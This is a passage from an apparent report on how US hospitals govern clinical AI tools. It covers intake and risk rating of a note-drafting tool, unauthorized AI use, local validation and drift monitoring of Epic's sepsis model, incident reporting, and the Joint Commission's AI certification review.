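The head of an outpatient clinic might, for example, ask for a note-drafting tool because doctors are finishing their notes at home in the evening. The table shows how a hospital that follows all three documents might handle the request. The order of the steps and the division of labour are illustrative, since the Joint Commission leaves both to the hospital. In a small hospital, one person may fill several of these roles.

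| Decision | Who takes it | Record it leaves | Where the demand comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the request go to review? | AI lead | Intake questionnaire; new inventory entry | Playbooks; register in the standards |
| How risky is the tool? | Governance group | Risk rating, with reasons | All three documents |
| What may the vendor do with the recordings? | Privacy officer and lawyer | Business associate agreement; data-use terms | Guidance and playbooks; data area of the standards |
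| Does it work well enough here? | Senior clinician, with IT | Model card; results of local tests | All three documents |
| What will patients hear, and can they refuse? | Governance group, with clinic staff | Script for doctors; written notice | All three documents |
| Who may use it, and after what training? | Clinic head | Training log | All three documents |
| Does it go live? | Governance group | Minutes, with any conditions; updated inventory entry; line in the board report | Guidance and playbooks; governance area of the standards |

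The AI lead should first check whether the hospital already has a suitable tool. Its electronic records supplier may offer a note-drafting feature, and using that could avoid sending recordings to another company. If the hospital still needs a new product, the request goes to the governance group.

The note-drafting tool's risk is hard to rate on CHAI's scale. A tool is low risk for human oversight if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts on it, and this one seems to qualify because a doctor corrects and signs every note. It is high risk for data transparency if the vendor reveals nothing about its training data. Its rating for distance from the patient is debatable. CHAI rates administrative support as low risk and anything that feeds into a professional's clinical judgment as high risk, and a visit note is a bit of both. The 2025 guidance suggests the lower rating,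 since it says hospitals can check documentation tools periodically and should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often.

The low score for oversight holds only if doctors read the drafts. Rob Allen, Intermountain's chief executive, described a summarization tool that turned a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room into a report that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A careful reader would catch that error, but a tired doctor at the end of a clinic might not, and the next doctor would find it in the record under a colleague's signature. If doctors start signing drafts without reading them, review has become optional in practice, and the tool should score medium on CHAI's scale even though the written procedure has not changed.

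The privacy officer then asks how long the vendor keeps the audio, who can listen to it, and whether the vendor will use it to improve its product. The purchase is most likely to fail at this point, as it did at CommonSpirit, so the hospital should get the answers before anyone spends time on testing. If the answers are acceptable, the lawyer writes them into the contract and an executive signs it. The clinic can then test the tool on a sample of its own visits.

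The governance group should write down before the final vote what result would lead it to reject the tool. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement recommends setting such explicit thresholds. They help because, by the time of the vote, the clinic has waited for months and the vendor has been helpful, so a mediocre test result will look better than it should. The group might approve the tool for follow-up visits only and ask for a report after 90 days.

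On the first day, the doctor explains the tool to the patient, who agrees to its use. The tool records the visit and drafts a note. The doctor adds a drug allergy that the draft left out, then signs the note, which goes into the patient's record. The hospital might also keep the original draft for a while to compare it with the signed note, although it would then have another copy of sensitive information to protect. Heavy corrections would point to a poor tool, while no corrections over several weeks might mean that the doctor has stopped reading the drafts.

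### Where the process fails

The whole sequence starts with a request, so it fails whenever AI arrives without one.

Software updates can add AI to a hospital's existing systems without the checks that a new purchase would prompt. For example, a patient-messaging system that a hospital has used for years might start offering to draft replies. Because the hospital hasn't bought anything, there is no intake form, risk rating or staff training. The old contract may not specify whether the vendor can use patients' messages to develop the new feature.

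The documents only partly address new AI features from vendors. The 2025 guidance calls for clear channels through which vendors tell the hospital about changes or updates to a model, but an entirely new feature has no one assigned to monitor it and receive those notices. The playbooks suggest annual vendor reviews, so the feature could run for almost a year before anyone examined it. A better safeguard would be a contract term requiring vendors to notify the hospital of any new AI feature and leave it switched off until the governance group approves it.

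*Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Imprivata in which nearly three-quarters of healthcare organizations deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least some of the time. Staff can now also build software with AI. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 surveyed leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. Such a tool has no vendor, so a hospital that relies on its vendor list would not find it.

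The other common failure is the use of unapproved chatbots, as when a doctor pastes the details of a visit into a public chatbot and asks for a summary. If those details identify the patient and the hospital has no business associate agreement with the company that runs the chatbot, the doctor has probably violated HIPAA. The hospital doesn't know the chatbot was used, so the tool is missing from its inventory, and any error in the summary will look like the doctor's own.

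In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 40% of respondents had encountered an unauthorized AI tool at work. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 17% had used one (15% of doctors and 19% of administrators). The headline's 57% seems to be the sum of the 40% and the 17%, which is valid only if no respondent is in both groups. One in ten respondents said they had used an unauthorized tool for direct patient care. The true figure could be higher, since people may be reluctant to admit this. But Wolters Kluwer sells approved AI tools to hospitals and Imprivata sells access controls, so both companies benefit when unapproved AI looks like a serious problem.

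Banning unauthorized AI tools does not remove the reasons people have for using them. Half of the respondents in the Wolters Kluwer survey cited a need for faster workflows. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson and Holmén (2026) analysed written answers from a survey of 357 physicians in Sweden. The doctors described using unauthorized tools for second opinions on rare cases, for paperwork and for keeping up with research, often to make up for gaps in what their employers provided. Petersson and Holmén argue that governance should not rely on prohibition alone. Their data are from the winter of 2023–24, and Sweden has different rules, but the motives they found are much the same as those in the American survey.

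For a US hospital, the practical approach is probably to offer an approved chatbot under a business associate agreement and tell staff clearly what they may put into it. If the approved tool is much slower or worse than public chatbots, staff will keep using those on their phones. It also helps not to punish staff who report a tool they have been using, because the hospital can only add tools it knows about to its inventory.

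## Testing and monitoring AI tools

Once a tool is in the inventory, the hospital has to test whether the tool works on the hospital's own patients and keep checking for as long as staff use it. The certification covers this work in its areas on bias and monitoring, but no published account gives a passing threshold for either, so a hospital probably has to decide for itself how accurate a tool such as a sepsis alert must be.

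### Questions for the vendor

Before a hospital buys an AI tool, Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI advise it to ask the vendor how the tool was tested for its intended use, how the vendor looked for bias and in which populations, and whether the vendor will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. The third answer is more informative because it commits the vendor to some work, while the first two can come from marketing material. The hospital and vendor should also agree during contract negotiations on who will monitor the tool after it goes live.

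Much of this information should be on the model card. CHAI keeps a registry of completed cards that hospitals can consult before contacting a vendor, and it suggests that hospitals encourage vendors to add theirs. The card needs careful reading because the developer writes it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five prediction models from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic records. The models performed worse in real hospitals than Epic's own figures suggested, and their results varied widely.

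Test results can mislead a buyer even when the vendor is honest. The test sites may differ from the buyer's hospital, and the vendor may define the disease in a way that suits its data. A buyer should check the card for the places and dates of the tests and for what the developer counted as a case.

### Rating the risk

A hospital cannot give every AI tool the same scrutiny. The 2025 guidance suggests first asking how close a tool is to decisions about patient care and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. CHAI breaks these questions down into 11 factors for patient safety and adds eight for data and technology.

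The sepsis alert rates high for closeness to the patient, because nurses and doctors use it as part of a clinical judgment. It seems to rate low for human oversight only when the alert goes off, because somebody then examines the patient before anyone gives antibiotics. When the tool misses a case, staff have no output to review, and those who rely on the tool may look less closely at the patient. CHAI also lists the time available to step in if the output is wrong, which is short for sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

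The billing coder is back-office software, so it is at the other end of the scale. It could still score higher on another of CHAI's factors, the risk that an error spreads, if a false diagnosis code stays in the record and other systems pick it up. Averaging the factors would be a mistake, because a tool whose failure could kill someone belongs in the group that gets the closest checks, even if its risk on every other factor is low.

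The rating also saves effort on harmless tools. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) reports that Bryan Health has five review groups, which cover clinical matters, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each has its own 12-question assessment. A separate workgroup first decides whether a proposed tool needs all five, so a scheduling chatbot, for example, may not have to go through all 60 questions.

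### What the accuracy figures mean

Three measures describe how well an alert works. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it matters most to the nurse who responds to them.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose a sepsis alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients:

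| | 2% of patients have sepsis | 7% of patients have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 70 |
| Cases flagged | 16 | 56 |
| Cases missed | 4 | 14 |
| Patients without sepsis | 980 | 930 |
| False alerts | 98 | 93 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 38% |

Nurses at the first hospital answer about seven alerts for every real case, while those at the second answer fewer than three. The tool is equally accurate in both places by the first two measures. As a formula, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who have the condition:

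positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Both rates of sepsis are realistic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found sepsis in 2.2% of encounters at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, and in 7.1% at Oregon Health & Science University.

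Most sepsis tools produce a score, and hospitals can adjust the threshold that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alerts. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is good for comparing two versions of a tool, but a ward manager cannot use it to work out how many alerts the night shift will get.

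### Epic's sepsis model, then and now

In the best-known test of a vendor's figures, published in 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared scores from the first version of Epic's sepsis model with the cases that occurred. The model produced a score every 15 minutes. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at the university between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

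Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With the threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33% and, on the same counts, a specificity of about 83%. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. The model identified only 183 patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, the people an alert is supposed to help.

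Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. The company had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to predict sepsis that doctors have already noticed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites other outside tests of the first version, with AUROCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

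Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can fit it to its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had first fitted it to their own records. It did better than the old version on every measure at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version in the same study. When they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, roughly double the old version's share.

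The 2021 numbers therefore don't apply to Epic's current product, but they are still relevant to hospitals that have not switched to it. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

Even the new version's performance varied a good deal from site to site. At Michigan, 13% of alerts were correct, compared with 20% at MetroHealth, although Michigan had more than twice the rate of sepsis among the encounters tested. By the arithmetic above, the higher rate should have made Michigan's alerts more reliable, but specificity was lower there (83%, compared with 96% at MetroHealth). Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performs better on infections people bring from home than on those that begin in hospital, which are harder to predict.

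The reported sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients accounted for 30% of sepsis encounters at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. Doctors may well have recognized many of the excluded cases unaided, but a hospital that expected the alert to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would be overestimating it.

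### Local validation

Because the same tool can behave very differently from one hospital to another, a hospital needs local validation, a test on its own patients and data. In CHAI's outline of a tool's life cycle, the hospital first does this test silently, then runs a small pilot, then deploys the tool more widely. In a silent test, the tool runs on live data but staff do not see its output, so a bad tool cannot harm anyone and staff reactions cannot distort the result.

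Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the new Epic model this way from March to August 2024, before deciding whether to use it. Its staff trained the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters, then had it score every adult patient and stored the scores where clinicians couldn't see them. Dutta and colleagues compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. They counted 5,832 cases among 198,494 encounters using the definition most common in research, but only 2,366 among the same encounters using one based on Medicare's quality measure. AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. A buyer therefore can't interpret a vendor's accuracy figure well without knowing which definition the vendor used.

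The model caught 82% of cases under the research definition, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, when its threshold was set to balance missed cases against false alarms. It also flagged a fifth of all encounters, and 11% of those flags were correct. No threshold made more than half of the flags correct. Whether this is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. Nine checks per case is reasonable if a nurse takes two minutes to look at each patient. But if the alert triggers antibiotics automatically, most of the people who receive them will not need them.

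A hospital copying this test should choose its definition and threshold before it sees any results, and count only alerts that come before staff have acted, since an alert that comes after a doctor has ordered antibiotics is too late to help.

Then it needs enough cases. An observed sensitivity is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with it. The Wilson method suits small samples. For an observed share p in n cases, with z = 1.96, the interval is:

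[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Cases flagged | Observed sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

The n in the formula is the number of patients with sepsis, which is much smaller than the number of patients tested. At 2% prevalence, a hospital has to test 1,000 patients to find 20 cases and 20,000 to find 400. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals had a combined 102 cases in five and a half months. At that rate, they would need almost two years to reach 400. Under the Medicare-based definition, they had 19 cases and would need about ten years.

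A small test is still worth doing because it can expose a gross failure. If a tool catches only 7 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 18% to 57%, which rules out the 80% the vendor advertised. For finer questions, a small hospital has to rely on results from similar hospitals or pool its cases with theirs.

### Checking for bias

A bias check tests whether the tool works worse for some groups of patients. The guidance recommends one before deployment and regular ones afterwards. Joyce and colleagues regard bias as a safety risk in its own right. They cite analyses in which models trained on skewed historical data underestimated risk in non-white patients, who then received delayed care and fewer alerts. They add that there can also be gaps between patients with different types of insurance, or between urban and rural patients.

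For the new Epic model, Wong and colleagues found no sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity independently made a major difference to performance. Dutta and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients under the research definition. This is somewhat reassuring, but AUROC covers all thresholds, while the hospital uses only one. Two groups can have the same AUROC but different shares of missed cases at the score that triggers the alert, so a hospital should compare the groups' sensitivity at its own threshold.

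Small samples are the biggest problem when a hospital checks whether a tool works equally well across patient groups. A hospital with 20 cases of sepsis might find 5 of them in one minority group. If the tool catches 4 of those 5, its true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%, so the result can't show whether the tool is fair. Recording "no bias found" would mislead later readers of the file. The hospital should instead record the check as inconclusive and keep collecting cases.

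A harder problem is that the research definition of sepsis counts patients only if somebody ordered cultures and antibiotics for them. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in one group, the overlooked patients don't count as cases, and if the tool misses them too, that isn't counted as an error. A larger sample does not fix this. A hospital could look for missed cases by reviewing the records of some patients who died or deteriorated without a sepsis diagnosis, though that takes clinicians' time.

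### Drift and updates

An AI tool that passes its first test can later get worse, even if no one alters it. Performance can change over time as patients, data or the software change, which is called drift. For example, a laboratory might start reporting a result in different units, or a new cancer ward might bring in patients unlike those the tool was trained on. The guidance recommends retesting tools regularly, comparing their outputs with known values, and checking that their data are current. Joyce and colleagues propose that the hospital set limits in advance and agree on how to respond if a tool crosses one.

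Dutta and colleagues recalculated the Epic model's performance every week and found no drift. They had about 240 cases a week, and the test lasted less than six months with the software unchanged, so the result is weak evidence of how a tool will perform in its third year.

Smaller hospitals need longer to detect a fall in sensitivity. Suppose the hospital with 2% prevalence sees 1,000 patients a month. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, the tool catches 12 of 20 cases instead of 16. One such month is very weak evidence of a decline, because the interval around 12 of 20 extends up to 78%. After six months, the count would be 72 of 120, with an interval of 51% to 68%, and the fall would be clear. By then the tool would have missed 24 more patients than it would have at 80% sensitivity.

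Some faults show up sooner in the number of alerts. If a broken data feed cut specificity from 90% to 80%, false alerts would double from 98 to 196 a month, and the nurses would probably complain within days. But alert volume would not reveal the loss of sensitivity, which removes only four of the 114 monthly alerts. A hospital needs to track both alert volume and sensitivity, and it should review every missed case without waiting for statistics.

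The way staff respond to alerts can also make a tool look better than it is. Wong and colleagues point out that alerts may prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Since those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, more of the flagged patients then count as true cases. To check for this, the team compared sepsis rates before and after the change of model and found no significant difference.

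According to the guidance, an update may require an unplanned check. Joyce and colleagues add that vendors should highlight any version change that may affect safety, and that a change may require repeating the original review.

A hospital that updates Epic's model cannot simply carry over its old settings. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, although both ran the same version on the same 0-to-100 scale. A hospital that kept its old threshold after an update could double its alerts or lose half of them. The four health systems in that study handled the switch well. They based alerts on the new version and kept the old one running in the background, so they could compare the two directly on the same patients.

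### Tools that write text

Sensitivity and specificity need a yes-or-no answer, and a note-drafting tool does not give one. Two doctors would write different notes about the same visit, and both notes could be good. NIST advises organizations to fit the evaluation method to the task. For a draft note, that means somebody has to compare it with the recording and count what it left out, what it invented and how much each error could matter. (The billing coder is easier, since a human coder can mark each code right or wrong.)

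Small samples are a problem here too. If a reviewer finds no serious errors in 50 notes, the Wilson interval for the true rate still extends to 7%. In a clinic that produces 1,000 notes a week, that could mean 70 notes with serious errors each week. If the reviewer finds none in 300 notes, the upper limit falls to about 1.3%. Few clinics will want to check 300 notes against the audio, so the doctor's reading of each draft remains the main safeguard.

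Language models also vary their output, so the same recording can produce a good note one time and a poor one the next. A hospital could record a few dozen mock visits with staff playing the patients, then run the recordings through the tool several times before purchase and again after every update. This would let it compare results on the same recordings without storing real patients' conversations.

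For routine monitoring, Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, usage data, and possibly a second AI that checks the first. The button is easy to add, but it records only the errors that a doctor notices. A second AI can check every note, though it may miss the same errors as the first. With a general-purpose chatbot, the hospital also has to decide which uses to test, because good results on visit summaries don't show that the chatbot is reliable on drug doses.

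### Switching a tool off

Some tools will fail these checks, so the hospital should plan its response in advance. CHAI advises setting clear criteria for decommissioning before they are needed. Joyce and colleagues also recommend a backup workflow so that care continues when the tool is offline. For the sepsis alert, nurses could screen patients with a paper score. The plan should name someone on every shift with the authority to turn the alert off, since a fault that starts on a Saturday night cannot wait for the governance group.

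A tool is harder to withdraw once a hospital depends on it. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both Epic versions silently at the same time, but could not because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Nurses who have worked with an alert for five years may be out of practice at screening without one. An occasional planned shutdown, like the drills hospitals run for failures of the electronic record, would show whether the substitute works.

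Hospitals can also withdraw tools that do no harm but are of little use. Every alert takes up some of a nurse's attention, so if a sepsis alert flags hardly any patients the staff had not already spotted, removing it may help nurses respond to the other alarms on the ward.

### Where incident reports go

People on the ward will notice some failures that numerical monitoring misses. The guidance advises hospitals to treat AI errors like any other patient safety event and record them, including near misses, in the system they already use. Its examples are an unsafe recommendation, a sharp drop in performance after an update, and biased output.

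Duke Health in North Carolina has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report. When someone selects it, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, alongside the people responsible for the tool. The reviewer records the severity, cause and remedy, even if nobody was harmed. Complaints unrelated to safety, such as a tool being awkward to use, go into a separate log.

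The flag works only if the person filing the report knows AI was involved. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, as Joyce and colleagues point out, but most hospital AI is invisible to them. A patient who finds a wrong diagnosis in the record will probably blame the doctor. So it would be sensible for the AI team to review unflagged reports too, at least for wards that use high-risk tools.

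The main existing way to report problems with an AI tool outside the hospital is through a Patient Safety Organization. Federal law generally keeps what a hospital prepares for these organizations out of lawsuits, which removes one strong reason not to report. If the tool is a regulated medical device, the guidance also refers hospitals to the Food and Drug Administration's reporting channels.

In August 2026, ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI errors. The network is free to use and has taken confidential reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI's staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider danger, they warn manufacturers, other providers and regulators. ECRI also runs a separate Patient Safety Organization, which has gathered more than 8 million reports of all kinds.

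ECRI published a survey with the announcement. Of the 124 respondents, mostly managers in quality, safety and compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small for a national estimate. The 35% who were unsure may be the most telling result, because spotting such errors is close to their job.

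In their 2025 guidance, the partners described CHAI's coming registry as an illustration of how voluntary reporting could improve quality. The registry now exists, but CHAI and Healthcare Dive both describe it as a place to find model cards, and neither mentions incident reports. Unless CHAI confirms that it accepts them, hospitals should report errors to a Patient Safety Organization or ECRI.

### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

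The guidance argues for keeping outside reports voluntary and blinded because compulsory reporting could create a regulatory burden that stifles innovation. It also argues that confidential reports from many hospitals let an independent body find patterns.

The argument from confidentiality is stronger. Near misses are more common than actual harm, so they provide much of the useful information, and a regulator could not easily prove that a hospital had withheld one. People report them when they feel safe doing so. A hospital that expects a penalty or bad publicity will be tempted to decide that the AI played no part. ECRI (2026) listed a culture of blame among its ten leading patient safety concerns for the year, arguing that it hinders learning.

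But the same list ranks failure to recognize and report harm higher, in fifth place. Voluntary reports come disproportionately from hospitals that already take safety seriously, so a tool that fails mostly at badly run hospitals could escape notice for years. ECRI says no central body in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong answers or how often those answers reach patients. The argument about burden also suits CHAI's vendor members, who would have the most to lose from a public count of failures.

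Mandatory reporting would also miss some errors. People cannot report errors they have not recognized, and many AI errors look like ordinary human ones. Hospitals already have legal duties to report serious harm from medical devices, but many documentation and administrative tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's authority. A hospital might therefore have no legal duty to report that a note-drafting tool had left out a patient's drug allergy.

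Compulsory and voluntary reporting suit different events. There is a good case for compulsory reporting when a patient dies or suffers serious harm and the hospital's own review finds that an AI tool contributed. The hospital has already investigated by then, so reporting adds little work, which answers most of the objection about burden. Near misses and minor errors are better left to voluntary, confidential channels. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider safe harbours, which limit legal liability for those who share information, and these could support both kinds of report. Both have to name the product and version, because a warning that doesn't identify the tool is nearly useless to other hospitals. The warning can leave out the reporting hospital's name and still protect patients elsewhere.

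Some of this information can be collected automatically, without relying on people's willingness to report it. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that does this for outcome data from certain AI tools at participating organizations. The registry sends each organization its own results and can reveal a decline in performance sooner than a single hospital could detect it. The same method would suit sepsis alerts, because a score and an outcome are recorded for every patient. It would be less useful for note-drafting tools, because someone still has to notice that a note is wrong.

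## How a review is carried out

The Joint Commission does not appear to have published its review guide for the AI certification. The closest public document is its *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025), written for an older certification on secondary use of patient data. The *Health Care Equity Review Process Guide* (2025), for hospitals working to reduce differences in care between patient groups, has more detail on what happens after a review. Most of the steps below come from these two guides. They are a good indication of what an AI applicant will face, but the details could differ.

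The only detailed account of an AI review comes from Joel Klein, chief digital and information officer of Hackensack Meridian Health, the first network to pass one.

### Before the review

Either a single hospital or a whole health system can apply for the health data certification. If a system's hospitals each handle their own data, the reviewer examines the corporate entity and a sample of the hospitals. If the corporate entity handles all the data, the reviewer does not sample hospitals. Sampling seems better suited to AI, because even a system with one central committee uses its tools on many wards. With sampling, however, a system's certificate could cover hospitals that the reviewer never examined.

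Once the application arrives, an account executive at the Joint Commission contacts the organization to check the details and answer questions. Applicants for the equity certification then upload documents to a secure website, including their strategic plan, their improvement plan and a list of staff training topics. An applicant for the AI certification should probably prepare its AI policy, a description of its governance structure and its AI inventory.

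Under the health data guide, the organization gets 30 days' notice of its first review. That is long enough to write a missing policy or get a risk rating signed, but not to collect six months of monitoring data. A reviewer who wants to know how a hospital normally works should therefore give more weight to dated records than to policies.

The notice comes with the reviewer's name, photograph and a short biography. If an organization applying for the AI certification receives a biography, it is worth reading closely, because no public account describes who the reviewers for this certification are or how the Joint Commission trains them. A nurse with 20 years of survey experience would be good at telling whether staff follow a policy, but might not notice that a bias check relied on five cases of sepsis. The applicant can reasonably ask whether the reviewer, or someone the reviewer can consult,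 knows how to read a validation report.

### The review day

Both guides allot one reviewer and one day, with more time for systems with several hospitals to sample. The health data review is by video, as Becker's Hospital Review also reported in *Joint Commission unveils new health data certification*. The equity review can be on site or virtual.

| Part of the day | Health data review | Health equity review |
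|---|---|---|
| Introductions and the organization's presentation | 45 minutes | 1 hour |
| Planning, with a check of documents or choice of cases | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Main examination | 3¼ hours on policies and processes | 3 hours following individual patients |
| Monitoring and improvement data | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Staff qualifications and training | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Final discussion and report writing | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
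| Exit conference | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Public accounts don't make clear whether AI reviews happen on site. Video is adequate for checking contracts and test results but worse for interviews, because the hospital can choose who appears on camera, while a reviewer on a ward can question any nurse who walks past.

The main examination in the equity review consists of tracers, in which the reviewer follows one case or tool through records and staff interviews. An equity reviewer picks at least five patients and traces each one's care through the departments involved, speaking to the staff who treated them. If the hospital can fetch personnel files quickly enough, the reviewer then picks files of staff met during the tracers and can compare, for example, what a nurse said about her training with the hospital's records.

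According to Klein, the AI review uses tracers too, but starts from a tool. For a sepsis alert, a thorough one might go like this:

1. The reviewer picks the alert from the inventory and asks for the vendor contract.
2. The hospital produces its risk rating, its local test results and the minutes of the meeting that approved the alert.
3. The reviewer asks what monitoring has found since then, and what the hospital did about it.
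4. On the ward, a nurse explains what the alert means, what she does when it goes off and whom she would tell if it seemed wrong.
5. The reviewer checks her training record.

Any of these can contradict another. Suppose the minutes show that the alert was approved for adult wards only, but a nurse on the children's ward has been answering it for months. The minutes and the nurse's conduct each look fine on their own, since she responds to the alert promptly. Only someone who follows the tool from one to the other will see the problem. The Joint Commission's fact sheet on certification lists finding faults where one process meets the next as one of the aims of a tracer.

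A tracer is much less likely to show whether the tool is accurate. Under the health data guide, the reviewer verifies that the organization has a process for validating algorithms, documents accuracy thresholds, and tests for discrimination. A reviewer who works this way will find out whether the hospital tested its sepsis alert, and perhaps whether the alert met the hospital's own threshold, but will not rerun the test. This is consistent with the Joint Commission's position that it does not certify tools.

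The equity guide also forbids recording any part of the review, including with AI transcription. If the same rule applies to AI reviews, hospital staff will have to take notes by hand.

### Scoring and the decision

Under the equity guide, every requirement the organization fails to meet becomes a "requirement for improvement". The reviewer places each one on a grid called the SAFER matrix (Survey Analysis for Evaluating Risk), according to how likely the fault is to hurt someone and how widespread it is. At the exit conference, the reviewer goes through the findings, and the organization can dispute them or produce documents that the reviewer hasn't seen.

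The organization then has 60 calendar days to correct every fault and send in evidence, with more evidence expected for riskier faults. The Joint Commission's central office, not the reviewer, makes the final decision within 10 days of the review. The guide does not explain how this deadline fits with the 60 days allowed for corrections. An organization with open faults probably gets its report first and its certificate after the Joint Commission accepts the corrections, but a hospital that needs a certificate by a certain date should ask the Joint Commission.

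It is less clear what a reviewer assessing AI use can cite as a fault. The standards leave the method to the organization, as Ken Grubbs told Healthcare Dive. A reviewer can therefore easily cite a missing policy, or one that staff ignore, but can hardly cite a poor choice. Suppose a hospital has set its sepsis alert so that only one alert in ten is correct. The reviewer has little to cite if the governance group discussed that figure and accepted it, but has an obvious fault to cite if the group never looked at it.

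This kind of review rewards hospitals for keeping good records, which has some value because staff can later challenge a decision when the reasons for it are recorded. But two hospitals could also pass the same review while tolerating very different error rates.

The findings mostly stay inside the organization. At the end of a health data review, those present see the printed report only if the chief executive agrees. Certified organizations can also look up their own review data in an online dashboard. Joint Commission Resources (2025), the Joint Commission's publishing arm, announced the dashboard for July 2025.

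### Fee, length and renewal

Public accounts of the AI certification don't list a fee. For accreditation, the Joint Commission charges an annual fee, plus an on-site fee in the year of the survey, both based on an organization's services and average daily number of patients. It might price the AI certification the same way, in which case a small hospital would pay less than a large one, but applicants will have to ask for a quote.

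Hospitals may also have to pay for the standards themselves. Joint Commission Resources' *2026 Sustainable Healthcare Certification Manual*, which covers another voluntary programme, costs between $99 and $249 and contains all the requirements and the review process. A similar manual for the AI certification would let hospitals not accredited by the Joint Commission read the rules before applying, at a price even very small ones could afford.

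Joint Commission certificates generally last two years, and this one probably does too, though the announcements do not confirm it. About halfway through, certified organizations have a call with the Joint Commission. In the equity programme, this is a virtual meeting with a reviewer about what the organization has learned from its data and what it has improved. According to the guide, the meeting has "no negative outcomes" unless the reviewer finds that the organization has not been actively working on improvement.

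Renewal requires a new review. In the health data programme, organizations get 30 days' notice of the first review but only seven business days' notice of a renewal review, which leaves them much less time to prepare.

In the two years before a reviewer returns, a hospital could change its note-drafting vendor, install several new versions of its sepsis model and acquire dozens of AI features through software updates. The Joint Commission certifies how a hospital manages its tools, and good management can continue when the tools change. But in many hospitals that management depends on two or three people. If the AI lead leaves in the third month, the monthly checks may stop even though the policy remains. The Joint Commission could find most such lapses at the halfway meeting by asking for an updated inventory and tracing one tool added since the review, which would take perhaps an extra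 hour.

### Hackensack Meridian Health

Hackensack Meridian Health announced its certification on 29 July 2026, eight weeks after the programme's launch. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), Klein said the method was "exactly the same as a hospital survey". The reviewer picked a tool from the inventory and asked to see everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data the network had used to evaluate it, and how the network had introduced it and rated its risk.

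The network had negotiated the long contract heavily with one of its biggest corporate partners. Klein thought it was a good choice because it showed how the network handles a complicated partnership. It may also have been a fairly easy test, since the biggest contracts get the most attention from lawyers and executives. A cheap tool that one clinic had adopted on its own would have been a harder test of the network's governance. Klein does not mention how many tools the reviewer traced.

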